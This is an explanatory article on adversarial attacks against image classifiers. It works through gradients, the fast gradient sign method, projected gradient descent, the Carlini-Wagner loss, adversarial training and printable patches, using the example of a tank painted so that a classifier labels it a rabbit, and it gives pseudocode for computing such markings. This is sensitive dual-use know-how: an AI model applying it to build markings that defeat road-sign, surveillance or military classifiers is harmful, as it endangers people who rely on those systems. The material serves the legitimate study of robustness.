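# Markings that make an image classifier mistake one object for another

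## How an image classifier assigns a label, and what an attacker may know of it

An image classifier is a program that gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as "teapot", "ostrich" or "fire engine". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic steps using millions of stored numbers called weights. People use them to identify plants and animals and to read road signs for self-driving cars. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small computed change to a photograph can make such a network output a wrong label, even one the attacker has chosen. An attacker can also put the change on the object itself, as paint or a sticker, without tampering with the camera or the program. A "marking" is any pattern put on an object for this purpose.

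Consider a tank painted with a pattern that makes a classifier label photographs of it as a rabbit. An ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet is enough for this example. Researchers have used this collection of photographs to train and compare classifiers for more than a decade. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest based on it, which began in 2010. The collection has more than 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). The official list of labels, ImageNet's *browse synsets*, includes "tank, army tank". An attacker who would accept any rabbit or hare has three labels to aim for, "wood rabbit, cottontail", "hare" and "Angora rabbit". The list also includes "half track", "cannon" and "jeep", which are relevant to the discussion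 below.

### From pixels to a label

ResNet-50 is a widely used classifier that anyone can download. The documentation for one version, PyTorch's *resnet50*, gives enough detail to follow a photograph through the process. The software first shrinks the photograph and cuts out a central square of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. The software scales these to lie between 0 and 1, then subtracts a fixed average for each colour and divides by a fixed spread. Fine detail in the tank's paintwork can affect the label only if it survives the shrinking.

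The numbers then pass through a series of layers. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products together, adds one more stored number called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. (Without that last step the whole stack would collapse mathematically into a single layer.) A lecture from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, shows the multiplying and adding on an image of only four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for the label "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the bias is 1.1. The score for "cat" is therefore

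0.2 × 56 − 0.5 × 231 + 0.1 × 24 + 2.0 × 2 + 1.1 = −96.8.

With the weights for "dog", the same four pixels give 437.9, a much higher score than for "cat". ResNet-50 does this kind of sum on a much larger scale, in layers that each work on the results of the one before. It is a convolutional network, which means that most of its layers slide small grids of weights across the image, using the same weights at every position. Its 25,557,032 weights and biases fit in a 97.8-megabyte file, and that size affects how hard it would be for an attacker to get a copy.

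The network ends with one raw score, called a logit, for each of the 1,000 labels. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. Here is the calculation for a photograph of an unmarked tank, with invented logits and only three labels.

| Label | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
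|---|---|---|---|
| tank | 4.0 | 54.6 | 0.867 |
| half track | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.117 |
| wood rabbit | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.016 |

The program outputs the label with the highest probability, here "tank". This is always the label with the highest logit, because softmax never changes the order of the labels. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave them unchanged. They must also sum to 1 over the labels on the list, and a plain classifier of this kind has no "none of these" label. A photograph of something that ImageNet has no word for therefore still gets one of the 1,000 labels, sometimes with a high probability. To have a tank labeled "rabbit", an attacker only has to make the logit for "rabbit" the highest of the 1,000, even if the tank doesn't look like a rabbit to a person.

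### Training, and what a gradient is

A training program sets the weights. It starts with weights that are close to useless and improves them using pictures that people have labeled correctly. For each picture, it computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. The loss is usually minus the natural logarithm of that probability. In the table above, where "tank" is correct, the loss is −ln 0.867, or about 0.14. If "wood rabbit" were correct, the loss would be about 4.14. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

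Developers test a trained classifier on pictures they kept out of training. The better of the two published versions of ResNet-50 puts the right label first for 80.858 per cent of such pictures, so it is wrong on nearly one in five even without an attack. Any figure for how often a marking works therefore has to start from pictures the classifier gets right without the marking.

The training program adjusts each weight according to how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The list of these responses, one for each weight, is called a gradient. An attacker designing a marking instead holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient over the pixels, which lists how a score would change if each pixel value went up slightly. In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the "cat" score is the row of weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0). Raising the fourth pixel by 1 raises the score by 2,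 and raising the second by 1 lowers it by 0.5. In a deep network the gradient differs from one image to the next, and a computer calculates it by working backwards through the layers, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one. Every step of that calculation uses the weights, which is why having them helps an attacker so much.

In the three-label example, suppose that the attacker wants "wood rabbit" and so treats it as the correct answer, with a loss of 4.14. The backward calculation begins with the rate at which the loss changes with each logit. For softmax with this loss, that rate is the label's probability, minus 1 if the label is the wanted one. This gives +0.867 for "tank", +0.117 for "half track" and −0.984 for "wood rabbit". Raising the rabbit's logit by 0.1 cuts the loss by about 0.098, and lowering the tank's logit by the same amount helps nearly as much. Changing the half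 track's logit has much less effect at this point. The computer carries these three numbers back through the layers and ends up with one number for each pixel value. Gradient attacks use the sign of that number to decide whether to make the pixel value lighter or darker, and its size shows how strongly a small change would affect the loss.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives the marked object any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a specific label the attacker chose beforehand, and its attack success rate is the share of attempts that do so.

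The invented logits suggest why a targeted attack is harder. To remove the label "tank", an attacker only has to close the gap of 2 between "tank" and "half track". To get "wood rabbit", the attacker has to close a gap of 4 and also raise "wood rabbit" above "half track". More generally, every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so the smallest change that produces some wrong label can never be larger than the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe an untargeted attack as a quicker, often less exact way of trying every target and keeping the closest.

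They also measured the difference on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that a network called Inception v3 had labelled correctly, each 299 pixels square, or 89,401 pixels. One of their attacks, which tries to alter as few pixels as possible, needed on average 48 altered pixels to produce any wrong label, 410 to produce a wrong label picked at random, and 5,200 to produce the least likely label. Forcing a particular label can therefore take about a hundred times as many altered pixels as forcing any wrong one. Yet the attack succeeded on every picture in all three conditions, and 5,200 pixels is still under 6 per cent of the image. A targeted attack thus remains possible for an attacker who has the weights and a good method, but a cruder method may be unable to produce the chosen label. In the same comparison, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount in a single step,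 produced some wrong label for every picture, but a randomly picked one in only 2 per cent of cases and the least likely one never.

These are averages over many pictures and labels, and the change needed to get a tank labelled a rabbit could be much larger or smaller. Carlini and Wagner edited image files, where an attacker can alter any pixel by any amount, but paint on a real tank allows much less precision.

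Still, the tank's owner has a reason to make the extra effort to choose the label. An untargeted attack on a picture of a tank may well end at "half track" or "cannon", because those labels probably start out closest. Anyone using the classifier to look for military equipment would be just as interested in those, whereas the label "wood rabbit" removes the tank from their search.

### Three attackers

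How much of this an attacker can do depends on what they know and control. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by both, and by whether the attack takes place during training or after the model is in use, among other things. Three combinations of these factors cover the case of the tank.

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can alter | When |
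|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider (black-box) | At most the answers to images that the attacker submits; perhaps only that a classifier is in use | The object's appearance | After training |
| Holder of the weights (white-box) | The architecture and every weight, hence the exact gradient for any image | The object's appearance | After training |
| Builder | Everything, including the training pictures and any trigger | The training pictures, their labels, the training procedure and the weights; later the object's appearance | During training, and again in use |

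NIST uses "white-box" for attackers who know the training data as well as the weights, and puts those who have the weights but not the data in an intermediate class, "grey-box". The difference matters little for computing a marking, because the gradient over the pixels depends only on the weights and the image.

In all three rows the attacker alters the object, not the image file. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, call an attack digital if it changes pixels after the camera has formed the image, and physical if it changes the object or interferes with the camera beforehand. A tank crew has no access to the enemy's image files, so it can only make a physical attack. Only the builder's attack, a backdoor, takes two steps. The builder has to teach the network a response to some pattern, and somebody later has to put that pattern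 in front of a camera. NIST remarks that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the images that the finished model receives.

### Weaknesses found and weaknesses planted

A marking can therefore work for either of two reasons, and almost every question about defence depends on which applies. The classifier may have a weakness that arose unintentionally in ordinary training, and the attacker has found a pattern that exploits it. Or someone who controlled the training may have built in a response to a particular pattern. That built-in response is called a backdoor, or trojan, and the pattern that activates it is called the trigger.

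The study of found weaknesses in deep networks goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial examples" for images with such computed changes. The attack was targeted, and in one set of pictures the network classified every altered image as an ostrich. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced planted weaknesses to the literature on image classifiers. Gu and colleagues trained a road-sign classifier to label stop signs as speed limit signs whenever a particular sticker was on them.

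Most of these networks seem to have such weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues produced a nearly invisible harmful change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. On handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable still left about half of them with the right label, while computed changes roughly a sixteenth as strong left none. A network can therefore do well on thousands of test pictures, including blurred and grainy ones, and still have such a weakness, because random changes almost never produce the right combination of pixels, which an attacker can find by using a gradient. Theorists have since tried to establish how general the problem is, and the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states its conclusion.

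Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in models that nobody has tampered with. They expect backdoors to persist even if those bugs are fixed, because a backdoor does not depend on a malfunction. Neural networks are built to recognise properties of an image and respond to them, and a network that responds to a yellow sticker is doing the same kind of thing as one that responds to long ears. A training method that made networks less sensitive to small changes in pixel values could therefore remove many of the weaknesses that attackers find in untampered models, yet leave a conspicuous planted trigger working.

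The two kinds of weakness also differ in how much choice the attacker has over the pattern. With a found weakness, the attacker has to use a pattern calculated from the weights, often a patchwork of colours that would be hard to paint accurately. The builder of a classifier has its weights too, and so can exploit any weaknesses that training left without planting one. Planting mainly lets the builder choose almost any pattern, so the marking that makes the classifier label the tank a rabbit can be a plain yellow square, which a crew could paint from memory.

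## Computing a pixel change that produces a chosen label

Anyone with a classifier's weights can calculate a change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. The simplest case is a change to only the image file, and the methods for physical markings build on it.

Let x be the photograph of the tank, a list of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and let d be a list of changes, one for each value. The attacker wants a d that meets three conditions:

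- the classifier gives x + d the target label, "wood rabbit";
- no entry of d is larger than a limit e, upwards or downwards;
- every value of x + d still lies between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image.

The limit e is a small number, unrelated to the 2.718 in the softmax function. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of 255 because an image file typically stores each value as one of 256 levels. A limit of 1/255 allows each value to move by one level, which nobody would notice. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change can start with a limit that works and one that fails, then keep halving the gap between them.

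### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose that "tank" leads "wood rabbit" by 10 logits. Call the rabbit logit minus the tank logit the margin, which therefore starts at −10. Its gradient has one entry for each of the 150,528 pixel values. Suppose that these entries average 0.02 in size, some positive and some negative. Raising a value by 1/255 where the entry is +0.02 adds about 0.00008 to the margin, and lowering a value where the entry is −0.02 adds the same. A single change of this kind is negligible. But if the attacker moves every value by one level in the helpful direction, and the gradient stays the same along the way, the margin shifts by

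150,528 × 0.02 × 1/255 ≈ 11.8.

The rabbit score is now the highest by 1.8. The values 10 and 0.02 are invented, but the same calculation works for any classifier whose gradient is known.

Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect, because about half of its changes push the margin the wrong way. If every entry of the gradient has a size of exactly 0.02, the changes mostly cancel and typically shift the margin by about 0.03. This is smaller than 11.8 by a factor of 388, the square root of the number of values. In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has only 3,072 values, a computed one-level change to each value would shift the margin by just 0.24 with the same gradient.

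### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this arithmetic into an attack. Their fast gradient sign method calculates the gradient of the training loss over the pixels once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by the full limit:

```
any wrong label:   x' = x + e × sign(gradient of loss(x, true label))
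a chosen label:    x' = x − e × sign(gradient of loss(x, target label))
```

The plus sign in the first line raises the loss for "tank", and the minus sign in the second lowers the loss for "wood rabbit". Either version takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. The attacker doesn't have to write the code, because the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents free software that runs the method with a single command.

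If a classifier is truly linear, no other change within the limit is more effective. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. The attack raised this to 99 per cent with e at 0.25. They also attacked GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, and changed its label for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon" by shifting each pixel value by about one level.

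The method is less reliable on deep networks in general. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that it produced error rates of 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet for limits from 2 to 32 levels, so allowing sixteen times as much change made hardly any difference. This is probably because the gradient describes the network only at the original picture. After a long step in that direction, the gradient is different and many of the changes no longer help. This matters more when the change must produce a particular label, which is consistent with the method's poor results on chosen labels in Carlini and Wagner's comparison.

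### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take short steps and recalculate the gradient after each. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with extending the gradient sign method in this way, and to chosen labels. The version now in general use, projected gradient descent, starts from a random change within the limit:

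```
d = random values between −e and e
repeat N times:
    g = gradient of loss(x + d, target label) over the pixels
    d = d − a × sign(g)              (step)
    d = clip d to between −e and e   (stay within the limit)
    d = clip(x + d, 0, 1) − x        (stay a valid image)
    stop if the classifier labels x + d as the target
```

"Projected" refers to the clipping. In a simple example with no random start, a pixel value begins at level 100, the limit is 8 levels and the step is 2. If the sign of its gradient entry stays the same, the value moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step would take it to 110, so the program clips it back to 108. If changes elsewhere in the picture reverse this pixel's effect on the loss after the third step, the fourth step moves the value from 106 back to 104. The one-step method can't make such corrections.

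The pixel change can be computed in a few steps. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255, with a limit of 8/255 on the total change, when they attacked pictures during training. They used 40 steps in many of their tests.

### The Carlini-Wagner margin loss

The training loss isn't ideal for an attacker. It keeps falling after "wood rabbit" has already won, so the program continues to alter pixels to no purpose. It also depends on all 1,000 logits, although only the highest of the other 999 stands in the way. Carlini and Wagner proposed a loss that measures the remaining gap directly:

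f(x') = max(highest logit among the other labels − logit of the target, −k).

With the invented logits from the earlier table (tank 4, half track 2, wood rabbit 0), f is 4. Suppose a few steps change the logits to 1.5, 2.0 and 1.8. "Half track" is now 0.2 ahead of "wood rabbit", so f is 0.2, and steps that reduce f now lower "half track" relative to "wood rabbit". Once the rabbit is ahead by k, f stays at −k and its gradient is zero. An attacker who sets k at 0 stops at the first tie. A larger k requires the rabbit to have a larger lead, which is useful if printing or photography will alter the picture afterwards.

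Carlini and Wagner then minimise two things together, the size of the change and the gap:

(sum of the squared entries of d) + c × f(x + d).

The number c sets how much change the program will accept in order to close the gap. If c is too small, the program finds it cheaper to leave the picture alone. If c is too large, it changes more than it has to. The attack therefore searches for a good value:

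```
repeat several times:
    use gradient descent to find the d that minimises size(d) + c × f(x + d)
    if x + d gets the target label: keep d if it is the smallest so far, lower c
    otherwise: raise c
```

The Carlini-Wagner attack is slower than projected gradient descent but tends to find smaller changes. It also uses logits instead of probabilities, which helps against very confident networks, whose probabilities can round to exactly 1 or 0 and leave a gradient of zero. The two methods combine easily, and Bartoldson and colleagues tested with 40 steps of projected gradient descent on the Carlini-Wagner loss.

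### Why the weakness exists

The arithmetic explains how an attacker exploits a gradient with many small entries, but not why training produces such a gradient or why following it so often leads to a confident wrong label when each pixel changes by only a few brightness levels.

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes the finding that the altered images fill dense regions of the space of possible images instead of lying at isolated points. This finding undermined an early proposal that they lie in rare pockets, scattered among normal images as the rational numbers are among the reals.

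Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small pixel changes can fool classifiers because the classifiers behave almost linearly. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights average m in size, then a change of e per value can shift the score by e × m × n. The possible shift therefore grows with the size of the picture even when e stays fixed. Deep networks aren't linear overall, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. This account fits two facts that the pocket explanation had not explained: one-layer classifiers have the same weakness, and a crude attack that assumes linearity often works on deep networks.

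*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. A network whose units replace negative values with zero is exactly linear within any region of image space where the same units stay at zero, and its slope can change where one region meets the next. If the linear account were literally true, a picture and its altered copy would lie in the same region. The test found that they didn't, and that the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation. That conclusion seems right if the assumption is that a network acts as one linear function around each picture. The result doesn't rule out the looser claim that many small pushes in a good direction add up, since they can add up across many regions. But the looser claim explains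 less, because it takes the average weight m as given. If m shrank in proportion as pictures grew, larger pictures would be no easier to attack.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues suggested why a network learns weights that let a small pixel change alter its label. Training rewards the network for using anything in the pictures that predicts the label. Some of these predictors may be faint, fine-grained patterns that people never notice and that a small change can reverse. On this view, a small change that makes the network label a tank "rabbit" adds real evidence of a rabbit, which people can't see.

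Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. They took a trained classifier and picked a random target label for every training picture. They then computed a small change that made the classifier output that label, and stored the altered picture with the target as its label. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled, with dogs called cats and ships called frogs. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels. It got 63.3 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a classifier trained on normal data.

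In a stricter version, all the pictures of a class received the same wrong label, so every dog, for example, was labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero, but the new classifier scored 43.7 per cent. The computed changes must therefore have carried information about the target classes that also holds for natural pictures. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the changes exploit random faults in one network. It would also explain why a change computed for one network often works on another trained on similar pictures.

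Several researchers published replies. Goh pointed out that the computed changes might contain faint traces of features that people use, and that the new classifier could have learned from those. He found some evidence of such leakage, though it seems too little to account for the results, especially in the stricter version. Nakkiran's objection is more damaging to the title's claim. He computed changes designed to fool one network but not others trained in the same way. These hardly worked on any other network, and a classifier trained on them learned almost nothing about natural pictures. Genuine "bugs" therefore exist, but Nakkiran had to add a special term to the loss to get them, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly find the shared, predictive kind.

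The weakness doesn't require faint features either. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* discusses an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network classified points instead of pictures. The points lay on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, so the classes differed only in distance from the centre. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on ten million new ones. Yet its learned boundary was wrong along most of its axes, and both spheres still contained points it misclassified. In a space with many dimensions, a boundary can apparently be wrong in many places that random testing almost never reaches.

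*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also gives a geometric explanation. It examines the region of image space that a network labels as, for example, "cat" with more than 90 per cent confidence. Salvatore and colleagues used gradients to change pictures of random noise until the network was that confident, then estimated how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied in. For a standard ResNet-50, they varied in over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with roughly 20 for natural photographs of a single class. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, almost any picture lies close to it. In a simplified model with 3,072 dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random picture to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the region went from few dimensions to all of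 them.

The noise already varies in every direction before the pushing begins, and the pushing stops as soon as the confidence passes the threshold. The high count may therefore mean little more than that every noise picture has a confident "cat" nearby, which nearly restates the problem. But Salvatore and colleagues also derived a prediction that could have failed, that networks with smaller regions by this measure would resist attacks better, and it held across 18 networks. This is a correlation, and even the most resistant networks had regions with far more dimensions than natural pictures have.

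The explanations are compatible, and the evidence seems strongest for the one based on predictive features. If that explanation is right, collecting more ordinary photographs won't remove the weakness, because the faint patterns predict the label in those too.

### Adversarial training

The main counter-measure is to attack the network while training it. Ordinary training picks weights that give a low loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training picks weights that give a low loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within the limit:

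minimise over the weights: the average over all pictures of [the maximum, over changes d within e, of loss(x + d, true label)].

The training program alters a batch of pictures with a few steps of projected gradient descent, using the current weights, to raise the loss as far as possible. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and repeats the process with new attacks as the weights change. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

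In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with pictures altered by the one-step attack. This cut its error rate on attacked pictures from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, whereas training with random noise of the same strength left it at 86 to 90 per cent. Madry and colleagues later replaced the single step with projected gradient descent, a multi-step method, and most later work has done the same.

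Researchers usually measure success by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack within a set limit. The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks on each picture and counts a failure if any of them produces any wrong label. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since an undiscovered attack might do better. An attacker who needs one particular label would succeed less often within the same limit than AutoAttack's failure rate.

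Without a defence, a classifier's accuracy under attack is close to zero. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, measured a fall in accuracy from 74.5 to 0.2 per cent for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Making a network bigger doesn't help by itself. *Dithering Defense* (2026) tested three sizes of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, on finding matching photographs of buildings. The models had 21, 86 and 300 million weights, and under every attack all three scored less than 1.6 per cent on the standard measure for that task.

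For defended networks, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles the results of 186 models from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. The table gives the best of these alongside other recent results. The usual limit on the pixel change is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Classifier | Test and limit | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust on the leaderboard (Bunzel) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
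| Adversarial training plus noise and filtering (Stalder and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 90.12% | 74.32% |
| Most robust on the leaderboard (Bunzel) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On both tests, the attacks change about one in five of the labels that the leaderboard's best model would otherwise get right. They change nearly all of an undefended network's correct labels, so adversarial training makes the attacks much less successful. But an attacker with several photographs to choose from would still expect to succeed with some.

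Other ways of training haven't changed the ImageNet figure much. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training from the start to a version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. The training used an internet collection of about a billion pictures. Its ImageNet accuracy was 60.0 per cent under attack at 4/255 and 74.8 per cent without attack. The original CLIP scored 0 under attack.

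Progress on CIFAR-10 has also been slow. Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record from 71 to 74 per cent in 2024, and Bunzel found no model newer than that year on the leaderboard in July 2026. Stalder and colleagues reached 74.32 per cent by adding random noise to each picture and then smoothing it with a filter that preserves edges. Their score falls to 73.00 per cent under a version of the test that allows for the randomness, slightly below the 2024 record of 73.71 per cent. Their main gain was in efficiency, as they used only about 35 per cent as much computation. They suspect that some of the protection when larger pixel changes are allowed comes from gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient hard to calculate but leaves the weakness in place. They still measured a real improvement when they used an attack designed to get round the filter.

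Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated from fitted curves that accuracy on attacked pictures would level off near 90 per cent as computing increased, and that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 by scale alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. In a small trial, people also labelled only about 90 per cent of the attacked pictures correctly. A change of 8/255 aimed at a robust network sometimes alters what such a small picture shows, so that its original label, such as "horse", is no longer fair.

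Something similar happens with larger pictures. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes work by Gaziv and colleagues, who computed changes against adversarially trained ImageNet networks and showed the altered pictures to people. The changes shifted people's judgements towards the target label too, while random changes of the same overall size had no effect. Making such a network report a rabbit may therefore require a pattern that looks at least a little like a rabbit, which would be a serious drawback if the marking is meant to hide an object such as a tank.

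The resemblance to human vision is only partial, however. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example "lion" versus "container ship". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, but their average had to be 50 per cent because exactly one of the two classifiers matched the person on every image. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the images. These agreed with people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time.

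Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's survey classifies 78.80 per cent of unattacked pictures correctly, against 91.0 per cent for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design, the average loss was 8.5 percentage points. A loss of this kind follows from the account by Ilyas and colleagues, because a network that has to ignore faint but predictive patterns gives up useful information. An army that rarely meets painted tanks might reasonably decide that the protection doesn't justify the extra everyday mistakes.

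The protection also depends heavily on the kind of change used in training. Stalder and colleagues found that a network trained with a fast form of adversarial training resisted most attacks well, but a Carlini-Wagner attack, which limits the total change instead of the change to each value, cut its accuracy to 20.9 per cent. A painted patch differs even more from the changes used in training. It leaves most of the picture unchanged and may change the pixels it covers by 100 levels or more, whereas the robust ImageNet networks were trained on changes of at most 4 levels.

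## Designing a marking that works when printed and photographed

A marking on a real object is subject to constraints that don't apply to an edited image file. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list four. The camera's distance and angle vary, as do the light and weather. The attacker can mark the object but not its background. A camera may not register a change of one or two brightness levels. Printers reproduce some colours inaccurately. Most designers of physical markings therefore make strong changes to a small area instead of faint ones.

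### Confining the change to one region

Let x be the photograph, as before, and let p be a pattern of the same size. A third list of values, the mask m, is 1 where the pattern covers the photograph and 0 everywhere else. The marked picture is

(1 − m)x + m p,

where each value in one list multiplies the matching value in the other. If a pixel value is 0.4 in the photograph and 0.9 in the pattern, the marked picture has 0.9 inside the region and 0.4 outside it. The attacker can use gradient descent as before, but adjusts only the part of p that shows. The limit e no longer applies, so each value of p can be anything from 0 to 1.

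Take a patch that covers 1 per cent of the picture, a square about 22 pixels wide. It contains about 1,505 of the 150,528 values. If the attacker changes each by 0.5 in the helpful direction, and the gradient entries again average 0.02 in size, the margin between "wood rabbit" and "tank" shifts by

1,505 × 0.5 × 0.02 ≈ 15.

That is more than the 11.8 from changing every value in the picture by one level, and it is enough to close the hypothetical gap of 10. The patch changes only a hundredth as many values, but it changes each by about 127 levels.

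This estimate is optimistic, because the gradient is unlikely to stay the same over a change as large as 0.5. Some values also cannot change by the full 0.5, since one that starts at 0.8 can rise by only 0.2. Even with many short steps, the program may produce a shift much smaller than 15.

### One patch for many pictures

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a patch that works on almost any photograph. The attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the scene, and can print the same patch many times or pass the file to other people. Brown and colleagues chose p to maximise

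the average, over images x, positions l and transformations t, of log P(target label | A(p, x, l, t)).

Here A is the operation that rotates and resizes the patch according to t and pastes it into x at position l. P is the probability that the classifier gives the target label. The logarithm makes the program concentrate on the pictures where the patch does worst. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.3 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than 0.1. In outline, the program runs as follows:

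```
repeat many times:
    pick several photographs at random
    paste p into each at a random position, size and rotation
    g = average gradient of log P(target label) over the values of p
    p = p + a × g, clipped to between 0 and 1
```

"Adversarial Patch" describes a patch computed against five ImageNet classifiers at once, including ResNet-50, to make them output "toaster". The researchers tested each patch size on 400 photographs, with the patch in a random place each time. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, was much less effective. They also printed a patch and put it on a table beside a banana. VGG16, one of the five classifiers, had labelled the scene "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, but after the patch was added it output "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. A patch disguised as a tie-dye peace sign still worked fairly well.

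This attack works because the classifier gives each picture only one label. The banana is still in full view, but the patch raises the logit for "toaster" above the logit for "banana". Brown and colleagues suggest that the classifier has learned to find the most salient object in a picture, and that the patch is more salient to it than any real object could be.

A patch that must work on any photograph needs more area than one made for a single picture. The tank's marking falls between these cases because it only has to work on that tank, but in front of trees, snow and buildings. The program could therefore average over pictures of the tank in many settings, with the patch always on the same part of the hull. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) compares these kinds of attack on road signs: a universal patch, a square of noise placed where it does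 most harm to one image, and sets of stickers made for signs. A version of the sticker attack did best.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, measured how a patch's success rate depends on its area, using patches made for single images with "toaster" as the target. Patches covering 2 per cent of the picture succeeded 72.2 per cent of the time. The rate was at least 90.7 per cent for patches covering 4 per cent or more, and 99.4 per cent for those covering 14 per cent. These results are for image files in which a program placed the patch at an exact position.

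### Averaging over views

A pattern computed for one exact view often stops working when the camera moves slightly, because its pixels then land in different places in the network's input. Brown and colleagues address this by averaging over transformations, a method they took from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), where it is called expectation over transformation.

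Suppose the gradient entries for one spot of the pattern are +0.06, −0.05, −0.04 and +0.01 in four views. An attacker using only the first view would make the spot lighter, but the average is −0.005, so the program makes it slightly darker. Another spot has entries of +0.03, −0.01, +0.02 and +0.02, which average +0.015, so the program makes it lighter, even though this does a little harm in the second view. After many steps, the pattern helps in most views, though it may not be the best one for any of them.

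Athalye and colleagues also wanted the object to look normal, so they chose the altered version x' to maximise

the average over t of [log P(target label | t(x')) − λ × difference between t(x') and t(x)].

The transformation t stands for everything that happens to the pattern before it reaches the classifier, such as rotation, a change of light or camera noise. The number λ sets how heavily the program penalises a visible change. The program measures that change in a colour system in which equal distances look like about equal differences to people.

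The method also works for solid objects. The program wraps the pattern round a computer model of the object and draws the model from a random viewpoint. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the drawing is a weighted sum of points in the pattern, plus a constant, so the gradient can pass back to the pattern through the same weights. If a pixel with a gradient entry of 0.02 blends two points 70 to 30, one point receives 0.014 and the other 0.006. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 views at each step. For objects they meant to print, they also included printer colour errors among the random changes.

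They picked every target label at random and tested against Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier.

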